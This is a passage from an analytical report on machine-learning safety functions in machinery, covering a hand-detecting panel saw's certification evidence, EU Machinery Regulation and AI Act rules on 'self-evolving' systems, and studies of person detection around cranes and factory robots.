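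The classification matters legally because, according to Beckers, an assistance system does not formally count toward the required risk reduction. German test bodies share a test principle for such systems, GS-BAU-70. It requires reliability and openness with the operator about what the system can do, but has no specific technical requirements for trained models.

The distinction is less clear in the workshop. The insurers' 2017 statement applies functional safety to assistance systems because operators rely on them. If people leave the guard off a Hand Guard saw as often as the accident reports suggest they do on other saws, the detector is often the only thing protecting the hand from the blade. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether owners leave the guard off more often once they have a detector.

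### "Almost completely prevented"

When the certificate was issued, Altendorf announced that up to 120 reportable accidents a month on German panel saws "can be almost completely prevented". The International Social Security Association (IVSS in German) gave the company a safety award in 2023. In its announcement, the association went further than Altendorf, crediting the winning machines with an approach that rules out serious hand injuries.

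IFA's finding doesn't show that these claims are false, since the detector's miss rate may be very low even though this hasn't been proven. But the claims need evidence about that rate, and IFA concluded only that the system was good enough to add to a guard. A hand detector also can't prevent injuries on saws that don't have one, or stop a saw from throwing a board back at the operator, a hazard that Altendorf's *Accidents at work involving sliding table saws* (2025) lists.

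The size of the problem depends on whom one reads:

| Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 177 accidents | 2014–2016 | Reportable accidents that BGHM evaluated |
| Up to 120 a month | Altendorf's claim in 2022 | Panel saws, no source given |
| 2,280 accidents | 2022 | Fixed table and panel saws, all statutory insurers |
| 1,929 accidents | 2024 | Fixed table and panel saws, all statutory insurers |

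The 177 accidents are those BGHM evaluated for its study. IFA's summary presents 177 as the number that occurred and gives the period as 2014 to 2017, so readers could easily conclude that table saws are about 40 times safer than they are. DGUV's national statistics for 2022 cover every insurer and include 2,280 accidents, which works out to the nine a day that Altendorf now quotes, assuming about 250 working days. Altendorf's earlier figure of 120 a month is lower, at 1,440 a year, perhaps because it leaves out table saws without a sliding table.

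Altendorf was still using nine a day in April 2026, although the 2024 figure from DGUV works out at just under eight.

### Results since 2022

IFA expected that pairing the detector with the guard would let people gain experience in the field, but little of that experience is public so far. BG BAU considers the system proven effective and reliable by a trial of 50 machines over 15 months, but doesn't report how many times the blade dropped, how many of those drops were needed, or whether anyone was hurt. The trial amounts to 62.5 machine-years, so even if nobody was hurt, it would show only that injuries happen less than about once in 21 machine-years. Injuries on ordinary saws are already rarer than that unless Germany has fewer than about 48,000 of them.

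The national figures are also of little help because they don't separate saws with a detector from saws without one. Accidents on table and panel saws fell by 15% between 2022 and 2024, but accidents on all stationary machines fell by 14%. New pensions for saw injuries fell by 30%, from 91 to 64, compared with 23% for all stationary machines. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

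Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023) summarises the most informative published test, in which the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation compared a saw that uses cameras with one that uses capacitive sensing. The institute moved test pieces towards the blades at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Both systems detected the test pieces and lowered the blade, but only the camera system prevented damage every time. This makes sense because at 2 metres per second a finger crosses the last 5 mm in 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves a capacitive system almost no time to react. The comparison is good evidence that early detection helps in fast slips, but much weaker evidence of how often the cameras miss a real hand, because the test pieces were not hands and Altendorf's release gives neither the number of runs nor a description of the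 pieces.

Since August 2025 Altendorf has delivered a new generation of the system. A laser now shows operators where the protected zone begins. The company has also changed the infeed area to make the saw more comfortable to use, and enlarged the dataset behind the model to reduce unnecessary drops. Operators can now temporarily disable the protection for certain defined uses, whereas in 2023 BG BAU had described Hand Guard as impossible to switch off.

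Fewer false alarms should make people less inclined to work around the system. But one way to reduce them is to raise the model's threshold for classifying something as a hand, which also increases misses. More training data may reduce both, and only a new test can show whether misses increased. Altendorf still calls the system certified but doesn't say in its announcement whether IFA or BGHM repeated the recognition tests on the new model.

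The off switch needs its own precautions. The insurers' 2017 statement allows an operator to disable an assistance system only while the relevant movement is stopped, and a signal must show for as long as the system is off. The food-machinery test body also requires the system to be active again the next time someone switches the machine on. Altendorf's announcement doesn't describe how its off switch works.

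BGHM already investigates serious saw accidents, so it is well placed to find out how the system performs. Its investigators could record whether the saw had a detector, whether the detector was on, and whether the guard was in place. A few years of such reports, with the number of Hand Guard saws in use and the hours they run, would provide the field evidence IFA hoped for in 2022.

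## European law on machine learning in machinery

BGHM and IFA examined the hand-detecting saw under Directive 2006/42/EC, the European machinery law at the time, which had no requirements written for trained models. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the directive on 20 January 2027 and addresses machine learning. Software that performs a safety function will count as a safety component, as a light curtain does, even when sold on its own.

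A forklift might use a camera and a frozen model to detect people on foot and brake when someone is in its path. Whether anyone outside the manufacturer has to examine this system depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving", a term the Machinery Regulation uses but doesn't define. An amendment in July 2026 changed how the EU's rules on high-risk AI will apply to such a forklift.

### When an outside body must take part

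Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product complies with the law. It is always the manufacturer's responsibility, and for most machines the manufacturer carries it out alone. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts.

Manufacturers of Part A products must always involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of these products. Four are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered fixing tools. The other two, which are new, cover safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such a system built in.

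Part B includes panel saws, hand-fed metal presses and protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of these products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following one gives a product a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities accept that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise.

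If the standards leave a gap, a Part B manufacturer needs a notified body too. In April 2025 a representative of EUnited, an industry association, asked whether manufacturers would be exempt if the standards came late. Commission officials replied that the law didn't allow an exemption, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

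Ordinary forklifts are in neither part. Without the camera, the manufacturer could assess the truck alone.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

At the same meeting CEMA, which represents makers of agricultural machinery, argued that "self-evolving" describes only AI that continues to learn after entering service, and that lawmakers would have written "AI" if they had meant all AI. The Commission's officials disagreed. In their view, a system belongs in Part A if it performs a safety function and nobody can predict how the machine will react.

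A speaker at a webinar reported by CEN (2024), a European standards organisation, had already given the same answer. The testing company Intertek (2025) also thinks the term covers frozen models, because their behaviour comes from learning even though the learning has stopped. Both sides have a financial interest, since CEMA's members would pay for the examinations and Intertek sells assurance services for AI.

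The wording of the Machinery Regulation favours CEMA's position. Its recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, refer to risks that arise during a product's lifecycle from "an intended evolution of its behaviour". A frozen model's behaviour does not evolve, since the model always responds to a given image in the same way.

However, the narrow reading would leave the two new categories nearly empty because, as Intertek notes, the vast majority of deployed models are frozen. It would also exclude the products that manufacturers were starting to sell. The Commission's reading is somewhat more plausible because the aim stated in the recitals was to close existing gaps on AI, although laws do sometimes anticipate future products.

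The Commission's test needs some refinement, though. A frozen model always produces the same output for the same image, but nobody can predict its response to an image it has never received. The test can cover frozen models only if the Commission means predictability in this second sense. Some learned systems would then fall outside Part A. For example, if a program learns from past data that a motor should stop above 85 °C, an engineer can read that limit and predict every reaction.

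This should partly answer CEMA's objection that even the most basic deterministic AI would need outside validation. CEMA also accepted that the law should cover machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can predict. A neural network that recognises people is arguably such a system, even if it stops learning after training. The two sides may therefore disagree more about terminology than about whether the law should cover the forklift camera.

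Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer to the question. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation and wants it ready by 20 January 2027. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), which coordinates the drafting, had 41 people working on AI and software. By April 2026 they had not agreed on a text. The group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) attributes this to a "wide variety of positions". Further meetings were due in June and July.

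### The two readings applied to the forklift

The result also depends on whether the forklift manufacturer builds the camera system into the truck or another company sells it separately.

| Product | If "self-evolving" includes frozen models | If it means only learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system built into the forklift by the truck's manufacturer | Part A: a notified body must examine the camera system | Not in Annex I: the manufacturer assesses it alone |
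| Camera system sold separately as a protective device | Part A: a notified body must examine it | Part B: a notified body must examine it unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |

The dispute currently makes little practical difference for the separately sold camera. No harmonised machinery standard deals with AI, so the manufacturer would probably need a notified body under either reading.

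Whether the built-in camera needs an outside examination depends on which reading is correct. Under the narrow reading, the rules are oddly more lenient for the built-in version, even though the person in front of the forklift faces the same danger in both cases. A cautious manufacturer can involve a notified body anyway. One that relies on the narrow reading saves time and money, but may have to withdraw the truck from sale if the authorities or the Court disagree.

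### What the notified body examines

When a machine has a built-in self-evolving system, the notified body examines only that system. The notified bodies agreed this in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The narrower scope keeps the examination affordable, but the examination could miss problems in how the system and the machine work together. For example, a forklift's camera system may detect a person 6 metres away, but the forklift may need 7 metres to stop if it has a heavy load and worn brakes. The manufacturer must cover such interactions in the risk assessment, though nobody outside the company necessarily checks that part.

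A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years from the date of issue. A manufacturer who obtained one in 2026 can use it only from 20 January 2027, and so loses part of that period.

Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the products must still meet any new requirements that apply to them, including those on AI. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describes a supplementary certificate for which a notified body examines only AI safety, protection against digital tampering, or both. A saw certified in 2022 could therefore keep its certificate and have only its hand detector re-examined.

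The notified bodies had also agreed that anyone examining AI in Part A products must meet the AI Act's requirements on independence and expertise, but does not need full designation under that act. They based this on an article of the AI Act that stopped applying to machinery in July 2026, so the recommendation needs a new legal basis.

### The technical file, updates and accidents

Before declaring that a machine conforms, the manufacturer must prepare a technical file containing the risk assessment, drawings and test results. For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data and how the developers tested it. The manufacturer shows the file to national authorities on request and to the notified body during an examination. Workers and employers have no similar right to see it, so a warehouse worker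 could not use it to find out how often a machine's camera misses people.

The Machinery Regulation has its own requirements for machines in use. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, manufacturers of machines with self-evolving behaviour must ensure that the system logs its safety-relevant decisions and that people can still intervene. Under the narrow reading of the disputed term "self-evolving behaviour", these requirements would not apply to a frozen model.

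A later change to a machine counts as a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It calls for significant new protective measures.

Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. For example, if an employer fits a camera kit to an old forklift, a kit that only sounds a warning is unlikely to count as such a change. A kit that brakes automatically could throw off a raised load or tip the truck. If preventing this takes significant new measures, the employer must carry out the same assessment as a manufacturer.

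A manufacturer's planned update is not a substantial modification, and the original risk assessment has to cover it. But nobody can assess the miss rate of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the most the manufacturer can do in advance is specify the tests that each new version must pass before release. If a notified body has certified the design, the manufacturer must also tell that body about changes that could affect conformity.

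Changes in the warehouse, such as new winter jackets that the model has trouble recognising, don't count as modifications. The employer then has to notice the problem, and knows about the jackets but probably not that the model has trouble recognising them.

The Commission can revise the lists in Annex I using accident data, which member states must send every five years. The contractor analysing the first set reported that the national data were inconsistent and had limited detail. Several participants in the April 2026 meeting wanted investigators to establish whether the machine was at fault. To cover cameras, accident records would also have to show whether the truck had one and whether it detected the victim.

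### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside conformity assessment of that product.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret both conditions broadly. One example is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop, which is similar to the forklift camera. Detecting dangerous situations can be enough to make a system a safety component, so one that only warns the driver may also qualify. Part B products count as high-risk even when the manufacturer uses harmonised standards to avoid assessment by a notified body.

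An assistance system can be a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, excludes from this category systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance". A camera meant to prevent collisions has a safety purpose, even if the manufacturer calls it an assistance system.

The disputed meaning of "self-evolving" therefore affects both who examines the camera and whether the built-in version is high-risk under the AI Act. Under the narrow reading, the built-in version is outside Annex I, so the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to it. In the other three cases in the forklift table, the camera is high-risk.

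Until July 2026, machinery was listed in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in that section, alongside each product's own law. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B. The AI Act still determines what is high-risk for Section B products, but the duties must be set out in the product's own law. The same arrangement applies to aviation, whose basic regulation was also amended by Regulation 2026/1744.

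The Commission must now add these duties to the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It will do so by delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within two months. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties start for high-risk systems in other regulated products. From 20 January 2027 until the acts apply, potentially more than 18 months, the forklift camera will have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

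### What the duties would mean for the forklift

The amendment names the parts of the AI Act that the delegated acts must reflect. Applied to the camera, they would mean roughly this:

| Duty | For the forklift camera |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify how the system could cause harm, for example by missing someone crouching behind a pallet or by braking so hard that the load falls, then reduce those risks and test the result |
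| Data governance | Show that the training and test images cover the lighting, clothing, postures and body sizes found in warehouses, and check whether the model misses some groups more often |
| Technical documentation | Record the model version, its data, the test method and the results before sale |
| Logging | Automatically record detections, braking and faults, and keep the records |
| Human oversight | Let the driver see when the system is off or impaired, override a mistaken stop, and learn what the camera can't detect |
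| Accuracy and robustness | Measure how often the camera misses people, including in glare and dust, and state its accuracy in the instructions |
| Quality management | Have written procedures for retraining, testing and releasing each version, and make someone responsible for them |
| Post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse missed people and needless stops from trucks in use |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities if the system may have contributed to a serious injury or death |

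The duty to state accuracy could help employers most, because it might give them the figure missing from the public documents on the saw. But the AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the manufacturer chooses how to measure it. Suppose the instructions state a miss rate of one in 1,000, and the manufacturer has run the 3,000 or so trials without a miss needed to support it. If people cross the forklift's path 20 times a shift, the camera could still miss someone about once every 50 shifts, and the driver would have to brake.

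As with California's driverless tractors, the log has no entry for a person the camera fails to detect. A manufacturer could get around this by saving the video whenever the driver brakes hard and the camera has detected nobody. Reviewers would then find at least some of the missed detections, which could be analysed in post-market monitoring. The video would also show workers, so the manufacturer and employer would need to limit who can watch the footage and for how long.

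Some of these duties do not fit easily into Annex III. Its title, as listed by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, refers to the "design and construction" of machinery, but companies carry out monitoring and incident reporting after the sale. The Commission will have to draft these duties so that authorities can enforce them. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, the effect of the reform will depend on the exact content of the delegated acts.

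### One standard so far

Regulation 2026/1744 lets manufacturers use the harmonised standards cited under the AI Act until the Commission cites harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation. Machinery that follows the AI Act standards is presumed to conform with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI, as far as those standards cover them.

In practice this covers very little. The Commission cited the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software. A forklift manufacturer that follows the standard can show that it has an orderly procedure for testing new models, but not that any of those models detects people reliably enough.

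Machinery standards are further behind. In January 2025 the Commission asked the standards organisations to cover AI-powered safety features, building on the general AI standards. The high-priority work was due a year later. Three months after the request, the organisations' representative knew of no machinery committee working on AI and suggested this could be because few machines used it for safety. EUROGIP reported that there were still no harmonised machinery standards on AI by August 2026.

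The standards organisations must also check about 670 existing machinery standards against the new law. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first list of standards under the Machinery Regulation. Where an old standard doesn't cover a new requirement, such as one on AI, the Commission will cite the standard with a restriction. The manufacturer of a product listed in Part B then can't rely on that standard alone to avoid assessment by a notified body.

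IBF Solutions also lists two international technical reports on AI and machine safety, including the one from which the IET took its order of preference. The reports describe methods, but following them gives no presumption of conformity.

### Objections from industry and unions

IBF Solutions reports that four manufacturers' associations asked the EU to postpone the two new categories in Part A. The associations represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment. The July 2026 amendment left both categories and their starting date unchanged.

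In its reply to a joint industry paper, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected to the industry's reasoning, pointing out that a notified body can obtain accreditation for AI without harmonised standards. The accrediting authority checks whether the body's procedures match the state of the art and whether its staff are competent, and the body demonstrates its methods on test models.

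The saw's type examination went ahead without a standard, which supports ETUC's point. Without a standard, though, one notified body could demand 300 hand approaches and another 3,000, and buyers couldn't tell from the certificates how many were required. That is a good reason to write standards quickly, and perhaps for notified bodies to publish their criteria in the meantime. It is a weaker reason to let manufacturers assess their own systems, because they would have no standard either.

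At the April 2025 meeting, a speaker from Pilz, which makes safety equipment, wondered why manufacturers saw outside certification as a burden and thought it good practice to share the decision with a notified body. Pilz is a sizeable company, but about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and a fixed examination fee is a greater burden for a firm that sells 50 machines a year than for one that sells 5,000. Under the Machinery Regulation's recitals, notified bodies should consider lower fees for smaller companies.

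Industry objected to double regulation. A manufacturer of a forklift with a safety camera would have had to follow the AI Act for the camera and the Machinery Regulation for the truck, with separate standards and possibly separate assessments. Companies in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies, raised the same concern with the UK government, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The department reports that industry welcomed the amendment.

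The AI Act already offered ways to reduce the overlap. Manufacturers could include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, and a machinery notified body could check both sets of requirements. The amendment does not free manufacturers from the AI Act entirely. They still need its definition of a safety component to determine whether the camera is high-risk, and according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, this definition is independent of the one in machinery law. How much work the reform saves will depend on how far the delegated acts merge the AI Act's duties with existing machinery requirements instead of copying them in.

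The UK government expects the immediate effect to be small. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), officials conclude that "relatively few machinery products" are likely to meet the high-risk threshold at present, and describe the rules as preparation for a developing market. They base this on discussions with companies and other stakeholders, including two meetings in Belfast, but give no count. The estimate also depends on the unresolved definition of "self-evolving". A forklift with a built-in camera stays below the threshold if the term excludes frozen models, but if it includes them, the number of high-risk products will grow as more trucks, cranes and robots rely on trained models to avoid people.

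## Detecting people around an overhead crane

An overhead crane runs on rails above a factory floor and carries loads past the people working there. The operator can't always see everyone below, so a sensor that detects people could warn the operator or stop the crane. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala, 2026) tests five trained models for this task in an indoor workspace.

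The crane study is a research project, so it needed no certificate. Its data and code have been released, and it reports the share of people each model detected. Altendorf's saw, by contrast, has a certificate but no published miss rate.

### What the crane study measured

A LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions and turns them into a cloud of points. It depends less on lighting than a camera and reveals less about a person's identity. The researchers fixed one 2.94 metres above the floor. From there, a person appears as a small cluster of points, with none from the parts of the body that face away from the scanner.

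All five models are published designs that other researchers had tested mainly on driving data, where the scanner faces outwards from a vehicle. Jayawickrama and colleagues trained the models further on 29 scans of three people and used one more scan to check progress. They kept this set small to see how little hand-labelling would be enough. They then tested the models on 76 scans of ten other people.

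Those 29 scans raised the share of people detected within 5 metres from 52% to 85% for a model called SECOND and from 43% to 73% for another, VoxelNeXt. Without the scans, two other models detected nobody. These poor starting scores show how much distribution shift a change of viewpoint can cause.

The table gives the results for the two best models. Recall is the share of people that a model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are people. Each row covers everyone up to the stated horizontal distance. The workspace ended at 4.5 metres, so the last row includes nobody farther away.

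| Distance from scanner | SECOND: recall | SECOND: precision | VoxelNeXt: recall | VoxelNeXt: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 82.8% | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Up to 2 m | 88.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Up to 3 m | 88.2% | 100% | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| Up to 4 m | 84.8% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 90.7% |
| Up to 5 m | 84.7% | 93.5% | 72.9% | 79.6% |

In their abstract, the researchers instead report average precision, which reached 0.97 within 1 metre and 0.84 within 5 metres. This score combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds, which is useful for comparing models, but a crane's detector has to run at one threshold. At the study's threshold of 0.45, SECOND missed more than one person in seven per scan. The researchers conclude that reliable detection is feasible, but a function that stops a crane would need a far lower miss rate.

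Each row of the table also includes the people nearer the scanner, so the table understates how quickly VoxelNeXt gets worse with distance. If people were spread evenly across the floor, 44% of those within 4 metres were more than 3 metres away, and VoxelNeXt detected only about 57% of that farther group. Its excellent score at 1 metre is based on only about 29 people, judging from the percentages, of whom it missed one. Even if these were independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

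SECOND typically took 46 milliseconds to process a scan, and VoxelNeXt took 35. A walking person covers only about 7 cm in 46 milliseconds. But the study describes the hardware inconsistently, as a server processor in one place and a graphics card in another, and the researchers still have to measure the running time on the small computer attached to the crane's scanner.

The researchers also tested two tracking programs, which link detections from successive scans to follow each person. Nobody had labelled each person's identity in the 80 test frames, so the researchers ran the trackers on hand-drawn boxes and used the output as the correct answer. The tracking scores therefore partly measure how consistent a tracker is with its own output on those boxes. The researchers partly acknowledge this by recommending that people check the identities by hand.

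The study reports no tests with a moving crane or a load on the hook, and no separate results for people who are crouching, lying down or partly hidden. It doesn't give the number of false alarms per hour, and no crane stopped in response to a detection. A scanner 8 metres up would be about five times as far from the head of a person directly below as the study's scanner was, and would get about 1/27 as many points from the head.

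### A safety case for the crane, stage by stage

A safety argument has to connect scores like these to a crane that stops in time. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for this. Each of its six stages has required documents and a template for the part of the safety case they support. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) gives a peer-reviewed version and reports uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

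Jayawickrama and colleagues did not use AMLAS. This section applies it to their crane only as an illustration, and the crane's speeds, stopping times and traffic below are invented. The auditor's questions are not part of AMLAS.

| Stage | Main documents | What an auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety requirements allocated to the machine-learning component | Do they follow from a risk assessment of the whole crane, including its load and operator? |
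| Model requirements | Machine-learning safety requirements and validation results | If the model met every number, would the crane stop in time? |
| Data | Data requirements, justification report, data generation log and validation results | Which people, postures and places are missing? |
| Training | Model development log and internal test results | Why this model and threshold, and how many others did the team try? |
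| Verification | Verification results and verification log | Who chose the tests, and could the developers have seen the data? |
| Deployment | Erroneous behaviour log and integration test results | What does the crane do when the model is wrong, and has anyone tried it on this crane? |

Suppose the crane must stop before its load reaches anyone. It travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes evenly for one second, so it moves 1 metre before it stops. A person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in those 1.5 seconds. If the load extends 1 metre from the point below the scanner, the system must detect people 4.4 metres from that point.

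AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole crane as given. If the risk assessment omitted the way a load swings when the crane brakes, every later document could be correct and the load could still hit someone. Hawkins and colleagues also want the scope to reflect other safeguards, including people. Having an operator watch the floor may justify a less demanding requirement for the model, but perhaps not if the operator stops watching because the detector usually works. Hawkins and colleagues list users' views as one source for deciding what risk is acceptable, so crane operators and the workers who attach loads would have a say.

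The team next translates "detect people 4.4 metres away" into measurable requirements for a model. The crane study counted a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, overlapped by at least 10% of their combined area. With boxes of 0.8 by 0.6 metres, a prediction could be 0.65 metres off and still count, although the average overlap for the two best models was over 50%. If the crane uses the predicted position, the required distance has to include that error and rises to about 5 metres, but the study has no results beyond 4.5 metres.

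The team also needs a limit on missed detections, which should be set per encounter between a person and the crane. Recall per scan doesn't show whether the system meets this limit.

AMLAS calls for checks that the scans match the workplace, cover its variety, have accurate labels and contain enough of each important group. Five postures, four kinds of clothing, five distances and three degrees of concealment make 300 combinations, but the study's test set had 76 scans. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is usually impossible, so they ask developers to find the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. A lack of scans of crouching people would be hard to justify in a hall where workers bend down to attach loads.

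The development log from the training stage should explain the choice of model. When the required distance is over 4 metres, SECOND is the better choice, although VoxelNeXt is better close to the scanner. If a team picks SECOND because of its score on the 76 scans, it has used those scans to make a design decision. Under AMLAS, those scans then count as internal test data, so the final verification needs new ones.

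Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather verification data to try to break the model, and to keep the data hidden from its developers. Otherwise the developers could fix the cases in the test without fixing the general weakness. For the crane, the verification team could ask people to crouch behind pallets, carry boards over their heads or wear dark overalls that reflect little laser light. The more dangerous the model's errors are, the more independent of the developers this team should be, and in the most serious cases it should belong to a different organisation.

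At deployment, the team predicts the model's errors, records them in the erroneous behaviour log and designs a response to each. For example, the crane might slow down and alert the operator if a scanner window is dirty. The system also has to monitor whether its operating conditions still hold. Under AMLAS, the team repeats this stage for every update, so a retrained model needs new tests on the crane. AMLAS has no separate procedure for accidents, but an investigator could check the log to see whether the team had foreseen the error.

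### Ten scans are not ten independent chances

A system can tolerate some of a model's errors by combining results from several frames. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that uses a model with 80% accuracy per frame to detect pedestrians, and acts on the majority result from recent frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. If every error occurred in all five frames, accuracy would stay at 80%.

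The difference is far larger for a run of misses. Suppose a crane's model has a recall of 99% per scan and makes ten scans a second. A person walks about 1.6 metres during ten scans. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten is

0.01¹⁰ = 1 in 10²⁰

If a model that misses a person on the first scan always misses them on the next nine, the chance that it misses them on all ten is 1 in 100.

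The true figure is likely to be much closer to 1 in 100, because the causes of a miss usually last longer than the tenth of a second between scans. A person missed in one scan will therefore probably be missed in the next. Someone crouching to attach a chain stays down for several seconds, their dark overalls don't change between scans, and a hanging load can hide them until it has passed.

Lasting causes account for most runs of ten misses, even when they are rare. Suppose only 1% of the missed scans come from situations in which the model misses the person for the whole second. These situations make up one in 10,000 of all cases, so the chance of ten misses in a row is at least that high, even if all other errors are independent.

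Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used laser scans from cars to test whether a limit on false detections still held when distance, weather or dataset changed. Their statistical test was conclusive in 168 of 240 comparisons when they treated every frame as independent, but in only five when they treated each continuous recording as one unit.

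According to a study of false car detections, a team that wants to show an error rate is below 1% needs at least 299 independent recordings without an error to choose a threshold, and 368 more to test it. The same arithmetic applies to missed people, as it did to the approaches to the saw. The crane study's 76 scans of ten people may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials.

Patel and Jung also found that when a threshold chosen under one condition still met the 1% limit under another, it rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A crane maker who limits only false alarms could likewise end up with a system that rarely stops the crane needlessly because it misses most people.

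Crane tests should count encounters and record how long each miss lasts. A second scanner on the other side of the hall would help detect people hidden by a load, because a load rarely blocks both views. It would help less in detecting people in unusual postures if both scanners used copies of the same model.

### Predicting when a detector has missed someone

A detector normally gives no signal when it misses a person, so another approach is to train a second model to predict misses. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes such a monitor for YOLOv8, a camera-based detector. The monitor also passes each image through DINO, a general-purpose image model. Small networks convert each model's internal signals into a list of 64 numbers. The monitor learns from labelled examples to make the two lists similar when the detector has found everyone and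 different when it has missed someone. In use, the monitor rejects an image if the lists differ too much.

On ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of people. When the monitor was set to give false alarms on 5% of the images where nobody was missed, the detector found 84.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted. The share of people missed in those images was less than half what it was for the detector alone.

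Recall on unfamiliar kinds of image rose much less, from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. That average includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos, which are unlikely to appear around a crane. Pictures with rain, snow or fog are a fairer comparison, and recall on those rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that recall reaches 85% on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but their results table shows lower recall on the unfamiliar ones.

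The monitor doesn't locate a person the detector has missed, so the crane would have to slow down or stop whenever the monitor rejected an image. If that happened often, operators would want to switch the monitor off. Both models receive the same image, and neither can detect someone hidden behind a load, so the monitor is least able to predict errors that persist over many frames because the view is blocked. Zimmermann and colleagues have yet to study how much delay the extra model adds, and a version for laser scans would need its own development and tests.

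### A learned safety monitor in a working factory

A laser scanner with a trained model has already slowed and stopped a robot on a production line. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot that inserts and solders cables in electric motors. They all work for the robot's maker, Neuromeka, and ran the test in its factory in Pohang, South Korea. The robot ran without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors, while workers came to load parts and collect finished motors.

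The safety monitor predicts ten times a second which parts of the space around the robot contain a person or another foreign object. If more than 0.1% of the stop zone is occupied, the robot stops. If only the surrounding slow-down zone is occupied, it slows to 70% of normal speed. A coloured light shows workers whether the robot is running normally, slowing or stopped.

The monitor's training data, as Kim and colleagues describe it, contains no people. In simulation, moving boxes of random sizes represented workers. The real data, less than eight minutes of the robot working alone, trained the model not to treat the robot's cables and tubes as obstacles. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it could also make the model miss a hand close to a cable, so someone should test for that.

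Kim and colleagues report detailed production results but not how often the monitor missed people. The operator came about every 12 to 15 minutes, or some 20 to 25 times during the run. Even if the monitor reacted every time, that would show only that its miss rate is below roughly one in eight. The slow-down zone also extends only 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. A hand moving at 2 metres per second crosses 0.3 metres in 0.15 seconds, during which the monitor makes one or two predictions.

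The robot's reduced speed provides some protection. Kim and colleagues calculate that at 70% speed a blow would carry at most 0.295 joules, which is below the limits they use for the hand (0.49 joules), arms and chest. This exceeds the limit for the face (0.11 joules), but they consider contact with the face unlikely because the robot works below head height. However, the robot slows down only if the monitor detects someone. Energy rises with the square of speed, so at full speed the blow would carry about 0.60 joules, which is above the limit for the hand.

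The monitor's benefit for production is clearer. When the researchers replayed data from ten motors, the monitor added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a conventional rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within a fixed distance. They describe the monitor as a "research prototype rather than a certified industrial safety system" and leave certification to later work. A factory that copied the cell would need other protection until someone had measured the miss rate.

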